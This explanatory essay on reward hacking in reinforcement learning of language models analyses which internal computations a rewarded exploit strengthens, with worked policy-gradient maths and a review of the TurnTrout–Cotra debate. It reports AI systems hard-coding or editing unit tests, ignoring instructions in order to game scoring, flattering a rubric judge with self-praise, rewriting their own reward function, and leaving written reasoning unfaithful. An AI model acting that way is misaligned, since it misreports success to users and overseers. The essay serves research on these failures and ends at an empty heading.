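# Which internal computation is reinforced when a model first exploits its reward

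## One exploit and the computations that could have produced it

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use it heavily on tasks where a program can check the answer, mainly mathematics and code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

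A model sometimes earns a high reward with an output that nobody wanted, which is usually called reward hacking. Training then makes that output more likely. It is harder to tell what else training makes more likely, because different internal computations can produce the same output and the reward is based only on the output.

The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output y a probability π(y|x) in each situation x. The *grader* is whatever scores the output, such as unit tests, a reward model, or another language model acting as judge. Most current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The chain of thought is an unreliable guide to what caused the answer, though it is the obvious place to look.

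### A lookup table that passes its tests

Suppose a user asks a coding model for a function that converts any whole number from 1 to 3,999 into a Roman numeral. Three unit tests, short programs that call the function and compare its result with an expected value, sit in the same folder, and the model can read them. They check 4, 9 and 40. The model returns this:

```python
def to_roman(n):
    return {4: "IV", 9: "IX", 40: "XL"}[n]
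```

All three tests pass, and in training the grader would give the full reward, but the function crashes when called with 5. The lookup table is an *exploit*, an output that earns reward without doing what the designers or the user intended.

That definition concerns only outputs, and so do the labels researchers use to count exploits. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens to models when training rewards misbehavior, a judge model marks a coding answer as a hack if it hard-codes the tests or passes them in any other way without solving the task. The judge reads the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. Such a count can be accurate without showing what caused any of the hacks.

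The Roman numeral example is invented, but Anthropic reported real cases of this behavior in its 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing). The model occasionally returned the expected test values instead of writing a general solution, or edited the tests to match its code. It typically tried general solutions first, ran the tests, saw failures and debugged. It special-cased the tests after repeated failures, often noting this in a code comment. Anthropic attributes the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, but that doesn't explain what the training changed inside the model.

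### Four routes to the same output

The processing behind the lookup table may have included some representation of the scorer. It could be paraphrased as "An automatic check will run only these three tests, anything that returns the three values will get full marks, and a dictionary is the quickest way to do that." This reasoning makes little use of how Roman numerals work. It is a *reward-targeting computation*, meaning that it represents the grader or the reward and selects an output because that output should score well.

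A *test-passing goal* is also about the tests, but the model aims only to make them pass. It treats passing as part of the task itself, without considering who is scoring or what the score leads to. It might reason that the converter still gets 40 wrong after four attempts, that the tests have to pass, and that writing down the answers will make them pass.

A *local heuristic* is a narrow rule from cue to action, such as copying in the expected values when they are in view and the last attempt has failed. The rule involves neither the reward nor the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give the example of a model that has learned always to mark difficult tests as "skip". METR, an organisation that tests the autonomous abilities of AI systems, describes what may also be a local heuristic in *Recent Frontier Models Are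 Reward Hacking* (2025). In one programming task, agents often assumed that the answers to the contest questions were on the machine and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers there. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled it, but acknowledged that trying to read answers that do not exist may not be cheating.

The model might instead have misunderstood the task, concluding that the user needed a stub covering three inputs so that the rest of the project would run, with the real converter to follow. In a *task misunderstanding*, the model sincerely holds a false belief about the request, and the lookup table is an honest attempt to fulfill the request as the model understood it. Gerson and Aditya warn in a research report on why frontier models cheat at board games that ambiguous instructions can explain actions that look misaligned.

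The Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports do not show which of these computations produced the special cases. Special cases that appear after several failures fit a heuristic triggered by failure, and they fit equally well with a goal of passing the tests after honest methods have failed. The comments that reveal the special cases are compatible with a reward-targeting computation, even though they look innocent, because comments do not affect whether unit tests pass.

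Reading the chain of thought is of limited help in identifying the computation. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions from two benchmarks with clues to the answer added, and scored from 0 to 1 how faithfully its written reasoning acknowledged the clues. The averages were 0.30 and 0.19, and the score for the type of clue that Anthropic labelled reward hacking was 0.00 on both benchmarks. So reasoning that never mentions a grader is weak evidence that the model didn't represent one. Explicit mentions are also ambiguous. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) points out that a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of how AIs reason in the training texts, a step toward some further goal, or a sign that the model values reward in itself.

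### Behavior, motivation and the word "reward"

Some of the confusion comes from the term "reward hacking", which a widely cited 2016 paper defined to cover two things that TurnTrout separates. *Specification gaming* means finding unintended outputs that score well, whatever the motive. His example is hard-coding the answers to unit tests. *Reward optimization* means choosing actions in order to raise the reward signal for its own sake. A blatant case would be overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. In his view, researchers have seen almost purely specification gaming in language models, which does not contradict his older argument that reinforcement learning will not by itself make reward a model's goal.

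The lookup table is specification gaming under all four accounts. Whether it is also reward optimization depends on the computation that produced it. Even a computation that targets reward would not settle the question, because the model might pursue reward as a means to something else.

Højmark and colleagues avoid this last difficulty by using a broader term, *reward-seeking*, for the degree to which a model represents its grader and its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The term applies whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other objective. The grader may also be an evaluation or a monitor of a deployed model. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on context, so the same model may reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training and hardly at all in ordinary chat.

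Højmark and colleagues disagree with TurnTrout about what counts as a reward optimizer. TurnTrout would apply the term to a model that reliably chose reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward, even if the model did not explicitly represent reward. Højmark and colleagues require that representation, so a sufficiently broad set of habits could meet his definition but not theirs.

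Reinforcing a behavior makes the same output more likely in similar situations, such as another lookup table when the model can see the tests, whereas reinforcing a motivation strengthens something that also pushes the model toward other actions in other situations. Gerson and Aditya call any internal computation that influences what a model does a *cognitive pattern*. They define motivations as the cognitive patterns that favor particular actions, such as a desire for reward, a desire to complete the user's task, or a concern that cheating is wrong. Knowing that a loophole exists, having the skill to use it, and expecting the task to be hard all affect how often a model cheats, but none of them is a motivation under this definition. So training on the lookup table might make a model quicker to spot loopholes while leaving its motivations roughly unchanged.

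The difference matters outside training because the model keeps the computation it learned even when the grader is gone. METR notes that its evaluations give the models no reward, so cheating there is presumably something they learned earlier. A habit of copying test values will spoil some code. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model guided by its grader has nothing to keep it to its developers' intentions when no grader is present, and good reason to prefer what looks correct when the grader is flawed.

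### Where the four accounts come apart

The four accounts predict the same lookup table as long as the situation matches training. Their predictions differ when something changes and the model detects the change.

| Source of the lookup table | The tests stop counting toward reward | The model comes to believe the grader wants something else | The user spells out that only a general function will do | A new kind of exploit becomes available |
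|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-targeting computation | It disappears; effort moves to whatever now earns the score | Output follows the believed preference, even against the user's | It persists, unless the message suggests that the grader will check | Used, if it should score |
| Test-passing goal | It persists while there are tests to pass | Little change | It weakens only as far as the instruction outweighs the goal | Used if it makes tests pass, otherwise ignored |
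| Local heuristic | It persists wherever the cue appears | No change | Little change, unless the new wording disturbs the cue | Ignored, unless it shares the old cue |
| Task misunderstanding | It persists while the false belief lasts | No change, unless the model takes the grader's taste as a clue to the user's | A general function appears | Ignored, unless it too looks like compliance |

These are predictions for pure cases, and a real network may well contain several of the four computations at once. The first two changes best isolate reward-targeting. Højmark and colleagues expect that a reward-seeker working hard to pass certain unit tests will redirect its effort once a cue suggests that those tests no longer determine its reward. They base their measurement on changing a model's beliefs about the grader.

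Clarifying the task is the easiest change to make, and developers and researchers do it routinely. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reproduces one instruction to stop if the tests contradict the function's documented behavior, and not to shape the code around them. Anthropic found that system prompts asking for general solutions further reduced special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But when METR told OpenAI's o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording, the instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When METR showed o3 one of its own exploits on a different task and asked whether the plan respected the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, so simple misreading seems unlikely there. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted, and an answer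 given afterwards is imperfect evidence of what the model represented while writing the code.

A heuristic can also ignore instructions, so an exploit that persists despite them does not show that the model is targeting reward either. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* comes closer to separating these two explanations. The model is told to give one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that another kind earns reward, so the hint is the only reason to give the wrong number. A version of o3 saved late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, sometimes followed the hint even when the researchers stated in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned.

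Clarification has another weakness as a test. If the lookup table does disappear, the model may have learned what the user wanted, or it may have treated the message as evidence of what the grader checks.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed of about 750 coding problems and 26 exploit types. In its finetuning experiments, the tendency to hack spread to other coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 models. Similar training can evidently have narrow effects in one model family and broad effects in another. Broad transfer is evidence against a local heuristic, but distinguishing a reward-targeting computation from a test-passing goal would require an exploit that raises the score without passing any tests.

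### Flattering a judge

All of this applies beyond code. For essays, medical advice and other work that no program can check, developers often use a second language model as a judge, which scores each response against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge can give high scores to responses that merely claim to be correct. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks medical and science answers with a second, stronger judge and finds that the policy learns to get higher scores from the judge used in training without writing better responses.

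Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score J as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, B is what the judge's biases add, and ε is noise. They define reward hacking as training during which the average of B rises while the average of r_true stays level or falls. Ordinarily nobody can observe r_true, so they planted a bias of their own. One judge scored the response normally, and a second looked for a chosen feature. The policy, a model with four billion parameters, received a bonus of 0.5 whenever the feature was present. In one condition the feature was open self-praise.

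The model learned to praise itself on both datasets, instruction following and health questions, and its total reward kept rising while the normal judge's score stalled or dropped. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

In the instruction-following runs, self-praise took hold at around step 478, while the use of certain favored words, which earned a bonus, took hold at around step 116. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because, early in training, the favored words tended to appear in good answers and self-praise in bad ones, so the reward for good answers increased the use of the words and held back self-praise. This explanation rests on only six runs, but if it is right, a feature can become more common because it appears alongside something else that earns reward.

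All four accounts apply here too. A model might praise its answer because a judge is reading and judges like confidence, or because it is trying to meet every criterion on the list and saying that it has done so seems to complete the job. It might have a habit of closing on a compliment, or it might believe that the user asked for a self-assessment. Descriptions of such cases tend to pick one of these explanations without arguing for it. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations "to fool rubric verifiers", which attributes a motive to the models. But a habit of self-praise that occasionally appeared by chance, and earned a bonus each time, would have produced the same training curves as those of Wang and colleagues, even in a model with no representation of a judge.

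## How a policy-gradient update distributes credit inside a network

In the self-praise experiment of Wang and colleagues, the bonus reached the policy as 0.5 added to a score. *Policy-gradient* methods turn such scores into parameter changes. They estimate how the expected reward varies with the parameters, then move the parameters in the direction that increases it. Deciding which actions or parameters to strengthen after a reward is called *credit assignment*. The arithmetic is cruder than finding the thoughts that led to the reward and strengthening those, which is how people often describe it, and the difference matters when several computations are active during the same exploit.

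### From a reward to a parameter change

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the basic rule, which he called REINFORCE. Suppose a model with parameters θ receives a prompt x and samples an output y with probability π(y|x), and the grader returns a reward r(y). The expected reward is the average over all possible outputs:

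$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(y)$$

The grader scores the text whatever produced it, so r(y) does not depend on θ. When the parameters change, only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible outputs. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced by π ∇log π:

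$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big]$$

This is an average over outputs drawn from the model itself, so a single sampled output gives an unbiased estimate of it. After each sample, the rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

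where α is the learning rate and r̄ is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. The difference r(y) − r̄ is the *advantage*, a measure of how much better this output scored than the baseline. Subtracting a baseline does not bias the estimate as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled output. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the model's own outputs is zero, and any constant multiplying it drops out.

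The baseline still makes a large practical difference. If every reward is positive and the baseline is zero, every sampled output becomes more likely, even a bad one. Williams points out that the policy can then settle on the worse of two outputs. He proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, but he had no general proof of where training ends up.

The term ∇log π(y|x) is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the direction to nudge that parameter to make y more probable. The reward enters the update only as a single number that multiplies the whole list. Williams describes it as a scalar "broadcast to all units" of the network. When the Roman numeral lookup table passes its tests, the full mark scales the gradient for that text. The rule has no term for whether a plan to satisfy the grader, a habit or a misreading produced the text. The computations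 that were running affect the update only through the gradient, which depends on the network's internal activity.

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of the whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The same advantage multiplies every term, whether the token belongs to a decisive line of code, an irrelevant remark in the chain of thought or a closing bracket. Williams had already noted that his rule spreads credit or blame uniformly over all the past steps of an episode, which he said made it especially slow to learn in episodic tasks.

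### Scoring outputs against each other

Developers of language models mostly use descendants of REINFORCE. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for a time the standard one, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and computes the advantage of output i from the group's own rewards:

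$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is then entirely a matter of how an output compares with its peers from the same prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The full objective also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy, by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities, and it includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. On the first update after sampling, the ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. Leaving the penalty aside, the gradient is

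$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\,|\,x, y_{i,<t})$$

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in output i. This is REINFORCE with a different baseline, a rescaled advantage and an average over tokens.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the Roman numeral converter and only one passes, using a lookup table. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the lookup table gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If it were the only success among 64 attempts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, its advantage would be 7.94. If all eight attempts used lookup tables, every advantage would be zero. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly when it is rare, and neither reinforces nor discourages it once every sample uses it.

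An exploit also has to appear in a sample before the update can strengthen it. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote among sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one sample was right. The paper suggests that training increased the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce, without adding much fundamental ability.

*DeepSeekMath* also shows that supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate given solutions, has a gradient of the same form with the multiplier fixed at 1. Training a model to imitate someone else's lookup table therefore differs from rewarding it for writing its own in the source of the text and the size of the multiplier. A version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and the steps that follow. This version outperformed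 the one that scores only the final answer. It can give early and late tokens different multipliers, but all the parameters still share one multiplier at any single token.

### Two computations behind one lookup table

A small example shows what that shared multiplier does inside a network. Suppose the model reaches a point where it will write either the lookup table or something else, and two internal computations bear on the choice. One is a local heuristic, set off by visible test values and a failed attempt. The other is a reward-targeting computation. The model's score for the exploit, called a logit, is

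$$z = b + w_h a_h + w_r a_r$$

a_h and a_r are the activities of the two computations in this context, and w_h and w_r are the weights that determine how strongly each activity promotes the exploit. The offset b is fixed at −4. The probability of the exploit is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Let the heuristic have weight 2 and activity 1, and the reward-targeting computation weight 0.5 and activity 0.2. Then z = −4 + 2 + 0.1 = −1.9, and p = 0.130. Now the model happens to sample the lookup table, which earns an advantage of 1, and the learning rate is also 1. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and the derivative of z with respect to each weight is the matching activity. The update is therefore

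$$\Delta w_i = \alpha A\,(1-p)\,a_i$$

which is the rule that Williams derived for a single unit with two possible outputs. The heuristic's weight rises by 0.870 × 1, from 2 to 2.87. The reward-targeting weight rises by 0.870 × 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.674. In the same context, the probability of the exploit is now 0.270, about twice what it was.

In other contexts, where only the heuristic is active, with activity 1, the update roughly doubles the probability of an exploit, from 0.119 to 0.244. Where only the reward-targeting computation is active, also with activity 1, the update raises that probability only slightly, from 0.029 to 0.035.

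The general formula for the change in the logit in a new context, with activities a′_h and a′_r, is

$$\Delta z' = \alpha A\,(1-p)\,(a_h a'_h + a_r a'_r)$$

So an update affects behavior in another context to the extent that the computations active during training are active there too. The rule does not favor habits. If the activities in the training context had been reversed, with reward-targeting at 1 and the heuristic at 0.2, one rewarded exploit would have raised the exploit's probability in the reward-targeting context from 0.029 to 0.073.

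If the reward-targeting computation is inactive in training (a_r = 0), the exploit starts at a probability of 0.119 and the heuristic's weight rises to 2.88. The reward-targeting weight stays at 0.5, and the exploit's probability stays at 0.029 in the context where only that computation is active. The update does not change the output weight of an inactive computation, even if that computation would have been good at finding the exploit.

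The qualification "through its output weight" is needed because the weights that produce the activities can also change. REINFORCE works with hidden layers, as Williams showed, because backpropagation (which passes derivatives backward through a network) carries the same signal to earlier weights. The signal arriving at computation i is A(1 − p)w_i, which in the original example is 1.74 for the heuristic and 0.43 for reward-targeting. Output weights thus gain in proportion to how active a computation was, while the weights that feed the computation receive a signal proportional to its output weight.

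Backpropagation sends a gradient signal even to a silent computation if its output weight is nonzero. In many networks, units output zero below a threshold, where their slope is also zero, so the signal stops there. Smoother units let some of it through. A silent computation can also change when the update adjusts earlier weights it shares with an active one, and such sharing is likely in a large network.

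### Three meanings of "gets credit"

A claim that training gave credit to a computation might mean that the computation's parameters changed a lot. It might also mean that the computation helped cause the rewarded output, so that removing it would have made the output less likely, or that it has more influence on behavior in other situations after the update. In the example so far, the heuristic gets more credit in all three senses.

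They differ when a concept is active but doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the model also represents that an automatic test will score its answer, with activity 1 but an output weight of 0, so this representation has no effect on whether the model writes the lookup table. The starting probability is still 0.130. The table shows how one rewarded exploit affects all three.

| Computation | Activity and weight before the update | Change in output weight | Exploit probability if removed before the update (0.130 otherwise) | Exploit probability where it alone is active, before and after |
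|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local heuristic | 1 and 2 | +0.870 | 0.020 | 0.119 → 0.244 |
| Reward-targeting computation | 0.2 and 0.5 | +0.174 | 0.119 | 0.029 → 0.035 |
| Unused concept of the test | 1 and 0 | +0.870 | 0.130 | 0.018 → 0.042 |

The unused concept did not contribute to the exploit, but its weight rises exactly as much as the heuristic's. After the update, it pushes toward the exploit wherever it is active. It also gains more influence than the reward-targeting computation, which did make a small contribution. So in this simple network, a passive representation of being graded can become a cause of exploits just by being active during a rewarded exploit. Experiments would be needed to tell whether this happens to a comparable degree in a language model. A concept that is active on many prompts would also take part in many other updates, some of which would lower its weight.

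Removing the concept after training would make exploits rarer, because the trained model uses its information about the tests to exploit them. The first exploit that training rewarded did not depend on that information, so the experiment could mislead someone about why that exploit occurred.

The mismatch is reversed for an established habit, which is responsible for nearly everything the model does in that context but hardly changes when rewarded. If the heuristic already produces the exploit with probability 0.99, then 1 − p is 0.01, and a rewarded exploit with an advantage of 1 raises the heuristic's weight by only 0.01.

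The size of a parameter change also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. The example used plain gradient ascent, but developers commonly train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Miahi and Belilovsky note that in stable training, Adam's steps depend mainly on the sign of the gradient and are close to the learning rate in size. On a first Adam step, the heuristic and reward-targeting weights would therefore rise by the same amount, even though one gradient is five times the other. If that amount were 0.87, the probability in the reward-targeting context would rise from 0.029 to 0.067, compared with 0.035 under plain gradient ascent. Adam can therefore strengthen a weakly active computation much more than its activity alone would suggest, but a computation whose gradient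 is exactly zero still gains nothing on that step.

### What comparing samples can separate

GRPO compares outputs to the same prompt, which might seem to help find out which computation deserves the credit. It doesn't help when the competing computations are active on every sample. Suppose that both activities depend only on the prompt, so that they are the same in all G samples. Let y_i be 1 if sample i contains the exploit and 0 if it does not. For a choice made at a single token, the average update to the weight of computation j is

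$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\, a_j \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(y_i - p)$$

Everything after a_j is the same for both computations. In the example of eight attempts and one lookup table, with p = 0.130, this common factor is 0.331, so the heuristic's weight rises by 0.331 and the reward-targeting weight by 0.066. With raw rewards and no baseline, the rises would be 0.109 and 0.022. Subtracting the group mean barely changes them here, and dividing by the standard deviation then makes them about three times as large. Neither step changes the five-to-one ratio. The baseline can correct for generally high rewards on a prompt, but if two computations always occur together, it cannot show which one the reward depended on.

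Sampled reasoning is different because it varies between attempts. Suppose that in four of the eight attempts the model writes a sentence noting that only three tests will run, and in the other four it writes something else at that point. Three of the attempts with the sentence then use the lookup table, as does one without it, and only lookup tables pass. Half of the attempts succeed, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The sentence receives three positive updates and one negative, for a total of +2, while the text written in its place receives a total of −2. Both totals make the sentence more likely next time. If lookup tables had been equally common with and without the sentence, both totals would have been zero, but the lookup table would still have become more likely.

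A policy-gradient update can distinguish a useful sentence from an idle one because sampling is random. Given the same preceding text, the model randomly writes the sentence in some samples and not in others, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns a drug to some patients and not to others. Averaged over many samples, the update's effect on the sentence's probability reflects how much writing the sentence raises the expected reward. Williams describes REINFORCE as "measuring the correlation between variations in local behavior" and the resulting variations in reward. A hidden activity that is the same in every sample has no variation to correlate with reward.

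With only eight samples, a sentence that doesn't affect the outcome will often appear in the successful attempts by chance and be reinforced anyway. The comparison also isolates only a string of words. The update strengthens whatever was active in the network when the model wrote them, by the same activity rule as before, so the words might come from a reward-targeting computation or from a habit of remarking on tests. Written reasoning can also leave out what shaped the answer, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's often did. If a model uses its knowledge of the grader without writing about it, the text may contain no variation for the update to use.

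Once the text differs between samples, hidden activities can differ too. If the sentence about the tests makes the reward-targeting computation more active in later tokens, that activity no longer cancels out when samples are compared, and the computation's weight can rise or fall relative to the heuristic's. A model that reasons aloud therefore gives the update more differences to act on than one that answers immediately.

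### Which parameters change in language models

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had changed only about 5% to 30% of their parameters. The comparison covered ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, and methods such as DPO that learn from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% of the parameters were unchanged. Supervised finetuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

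Two experiments, one using DPO and one using an on-policy method called PRIME, retrained the starting model but updated only the parameters that full training had changed. This produced almost the same model, with every parameter within 0.0001 of its fully trained value. The retrained PRIME model scored 72.2 on a mathematics test, against 69.8 for the fully trained one.

Reinforcement learning changed few parameters compared with the size of the model, but they were spread across nearly all of its weight matrices, with the normalization layers as the main exception. The change to each matrix also had nearly full rank, so it could not be reduced to a few directions. The changed parameters therefore do not form a separate circuit that one could inspect for a habit or a reward-targeting computation.

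Rounding accounts for much of the apparent sparsity. Most of these models store and use their parameters in BF16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a parameter's value. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of up to seven billion parameters with GRPO and found that about 99% of the parameters received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% looked unchanged afterward. At the small learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, the changes were lost in rounding. The trainer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, where small changes can add up until they are visible in BF16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one GRPO run, only 0.54% of the parameters in the 32-bit copy stayed the same after an update.

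These measurements conflict with one inference Mukherjee and colleagues drew from the PRIME run, that about 70% of the parameters remained untouched throughout training. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that the sparsity comes from zero gradients, since it largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. With a measure better suited to BF16, they found that between 36% and 92% of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised finetuning. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer parameters than supervised finetuning, but in some models the "small subnetwork" it changed was more than half of the network.

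Rounding may not be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues argue that small changes would eventually add up in the 32-bit copy and cross the threshold, so something else must also be concentrating the larger changes in particular places. They compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, the sets of changed parameters overlapped by about 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give roughly 0.37 to 0.47. When they rotated the network's internal coordinates without changing its behavior, the overlap no longer exceeded chance. They conclude that where the changes occur depends mainly on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the data or the training recipe.

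If they are right, the location of a parameter change is weak evidence of what training rewarded. Training on mathematics and training on code altered many of the same parameters, and the same might be true of training a model to write lookup tables and training it to write general functions. The two studies looked at models trained on ordinary mathematics, code and preference data, and did not compare models that had learned exploits with models that had not. Even a precise map of changed parameters measures credit only as parameter change. The same weight can contribute to a heuristic in one context and a reward-targeting computation in another, and thousands of changes that are each too small to survive rounding can together alter what the model writes.

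## How competing computations gain or lose ground over many updates

Training repeats the policy-gradient update thousands of times, and each update changes which outputs the model samples next. A computation that gains influence early then produces more of the outputs that later updates reinforce. Whether a model ends up habitually writing lookup tables or reasoning about its grader can therefore depend on which was more common when training began, as well as on how much reward each earns.

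### Does thinking about reward have to come first?

TurnTrout's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the starting point matters a great deal. His first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The pizza triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts that led to the first bite, such as "the shop is nearby" or "seeing my friends will be fun", more likely in similar situations. None of those thoughts was about reward, so no thought about reward gets stronger. If the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have been strengthened too, and enough repetitions could produce someone who cares about reward itself.

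TurnTrout applies the same reasoning to an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the AI puts trash in a bin. The network is processing trash and bins at that moment, so the updates strengthen the processing that recognizes trash and picks it up. Reward comes with every success, but that alone doesn't make the AI think early on that putting trash away leads to reward. If it did, TurnTrout argues, an AI trained in a blue room should also come to think that putting trash away leads to blue walls.

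He argues that by the time the AI understands the button, it already has aims that concern trash. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and that it would then put away less trash, so it has a reason not to press. He expected intelligent agents to develop some weaker interest in reward, but not to make reward their main goal.

He later narrowed the argument twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the claim that policy-gradient methods generally reinforce the computations that came before the reward, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This correction fits the worked example of a single update, in which a concept of the test that the model had not used gained as much weight as the heuristic that caused the exploit. In 2023 he added that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods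 such as REINFORCE and PPO, which do not plan with an explicit model of the environment.

In the 2022 essay, TurnTrout noted that he had not yet analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. That turned out to be a serious gap. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he gives up the argument that thoughts about reward would come too late to become central, because pretraining already includes text about rewards, graders and reward-obsessed AIs. A model can therefore think "only three tests will run" in the first batch of reinforcement learning, and the update can strengthen that thought. TurnTrout adds that a model might imitate the stereotype of an AI that always wants reward, and that developers could probably train a model to prioritize reward quite easily if they tried.

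TurnTrout still maintains that reward is not by definition the goal of a trained system. He also predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he proposes a behavioral criterion for recognizing one. As evidence he cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Claude rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But rewriting the reward function is an extreme case, and he acknowledges that he has no experimental data on models that choose ordinary actions because those actions should score well. Writing a lookup table to satisfy the grader would be one such action.

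### Selection for high reward

Some critics think the argument pays too much attention to which computations come first. They see training as a search for parameters that earn high reward. When completing the task and earning reward call for different actions, they argue, a model that understands its situation will earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded. They therefore expect training to favor reward-targeting computations over time, even if these are rare at the start.

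TurnTrout replies that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that aims at it. Evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce animals whose goal is to spread their genes. He also points out that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

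The second reply is less convincing when exploits are available. Rewarding the lookup table favors some computations over a sincere attempt to help the user, but it doesn't favor reward-targeting over a test-passing goal or a heuristic that copies test values, because all three earn the same reward.

TurnTrout also disputes the mathematical support for the selection view. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms reach the policy with the highest reward, but their conditions do not hold in realistic training. If they did, he writes, a person's learning algorithm could force them to travel across the world to take a highly rewarding drug they had never tried. A real agent doesn't try every action, so nothing guarantees that it will find the most rewarding one.

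In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra proposes a test for people who doubt that training will lead a model to use a capability it is rewarded for using. They would show that a pretrained model has a capability, such as recognizing red, and describe training that rewards its use, such as rewarding the model for approaching red objects. They would then have to predict correctly that the model would do something else specific, such as approach purple objects. Cotra expects most people to agree that such a result would be very hard to produce.

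Her challenge is a good reason to expect a model that knows about graders to use that knowledge when doing so raises the reward. It is a weaker reason to expect that knowledge to prevail over alternatives that produce the same reward. In her example, approaching purple objects would presumably reduce the model's reward, whereas copying test values would not reduce it as long as the tests stay visible.

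A commenter on TurnTrout's later essay takes a position between the two. The commenter argues that models like o3 seem to aim to "solve the task" and will try strange things that training never directly rewarded. Their version of solving the task can include tampering with test code, so it is closer to what the grader rewards than to what people intended. But the commenter doubts that o3 would overwrite its own reward signal if it could. Another participant asks why the distinction should matter, since a deployed model will presumably have no reward signal to overwrite. One reply is that making the reward function hard to exploit would become more important if developers were confident they had a true reward optimizer.

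### Different motivations that fit training equally well

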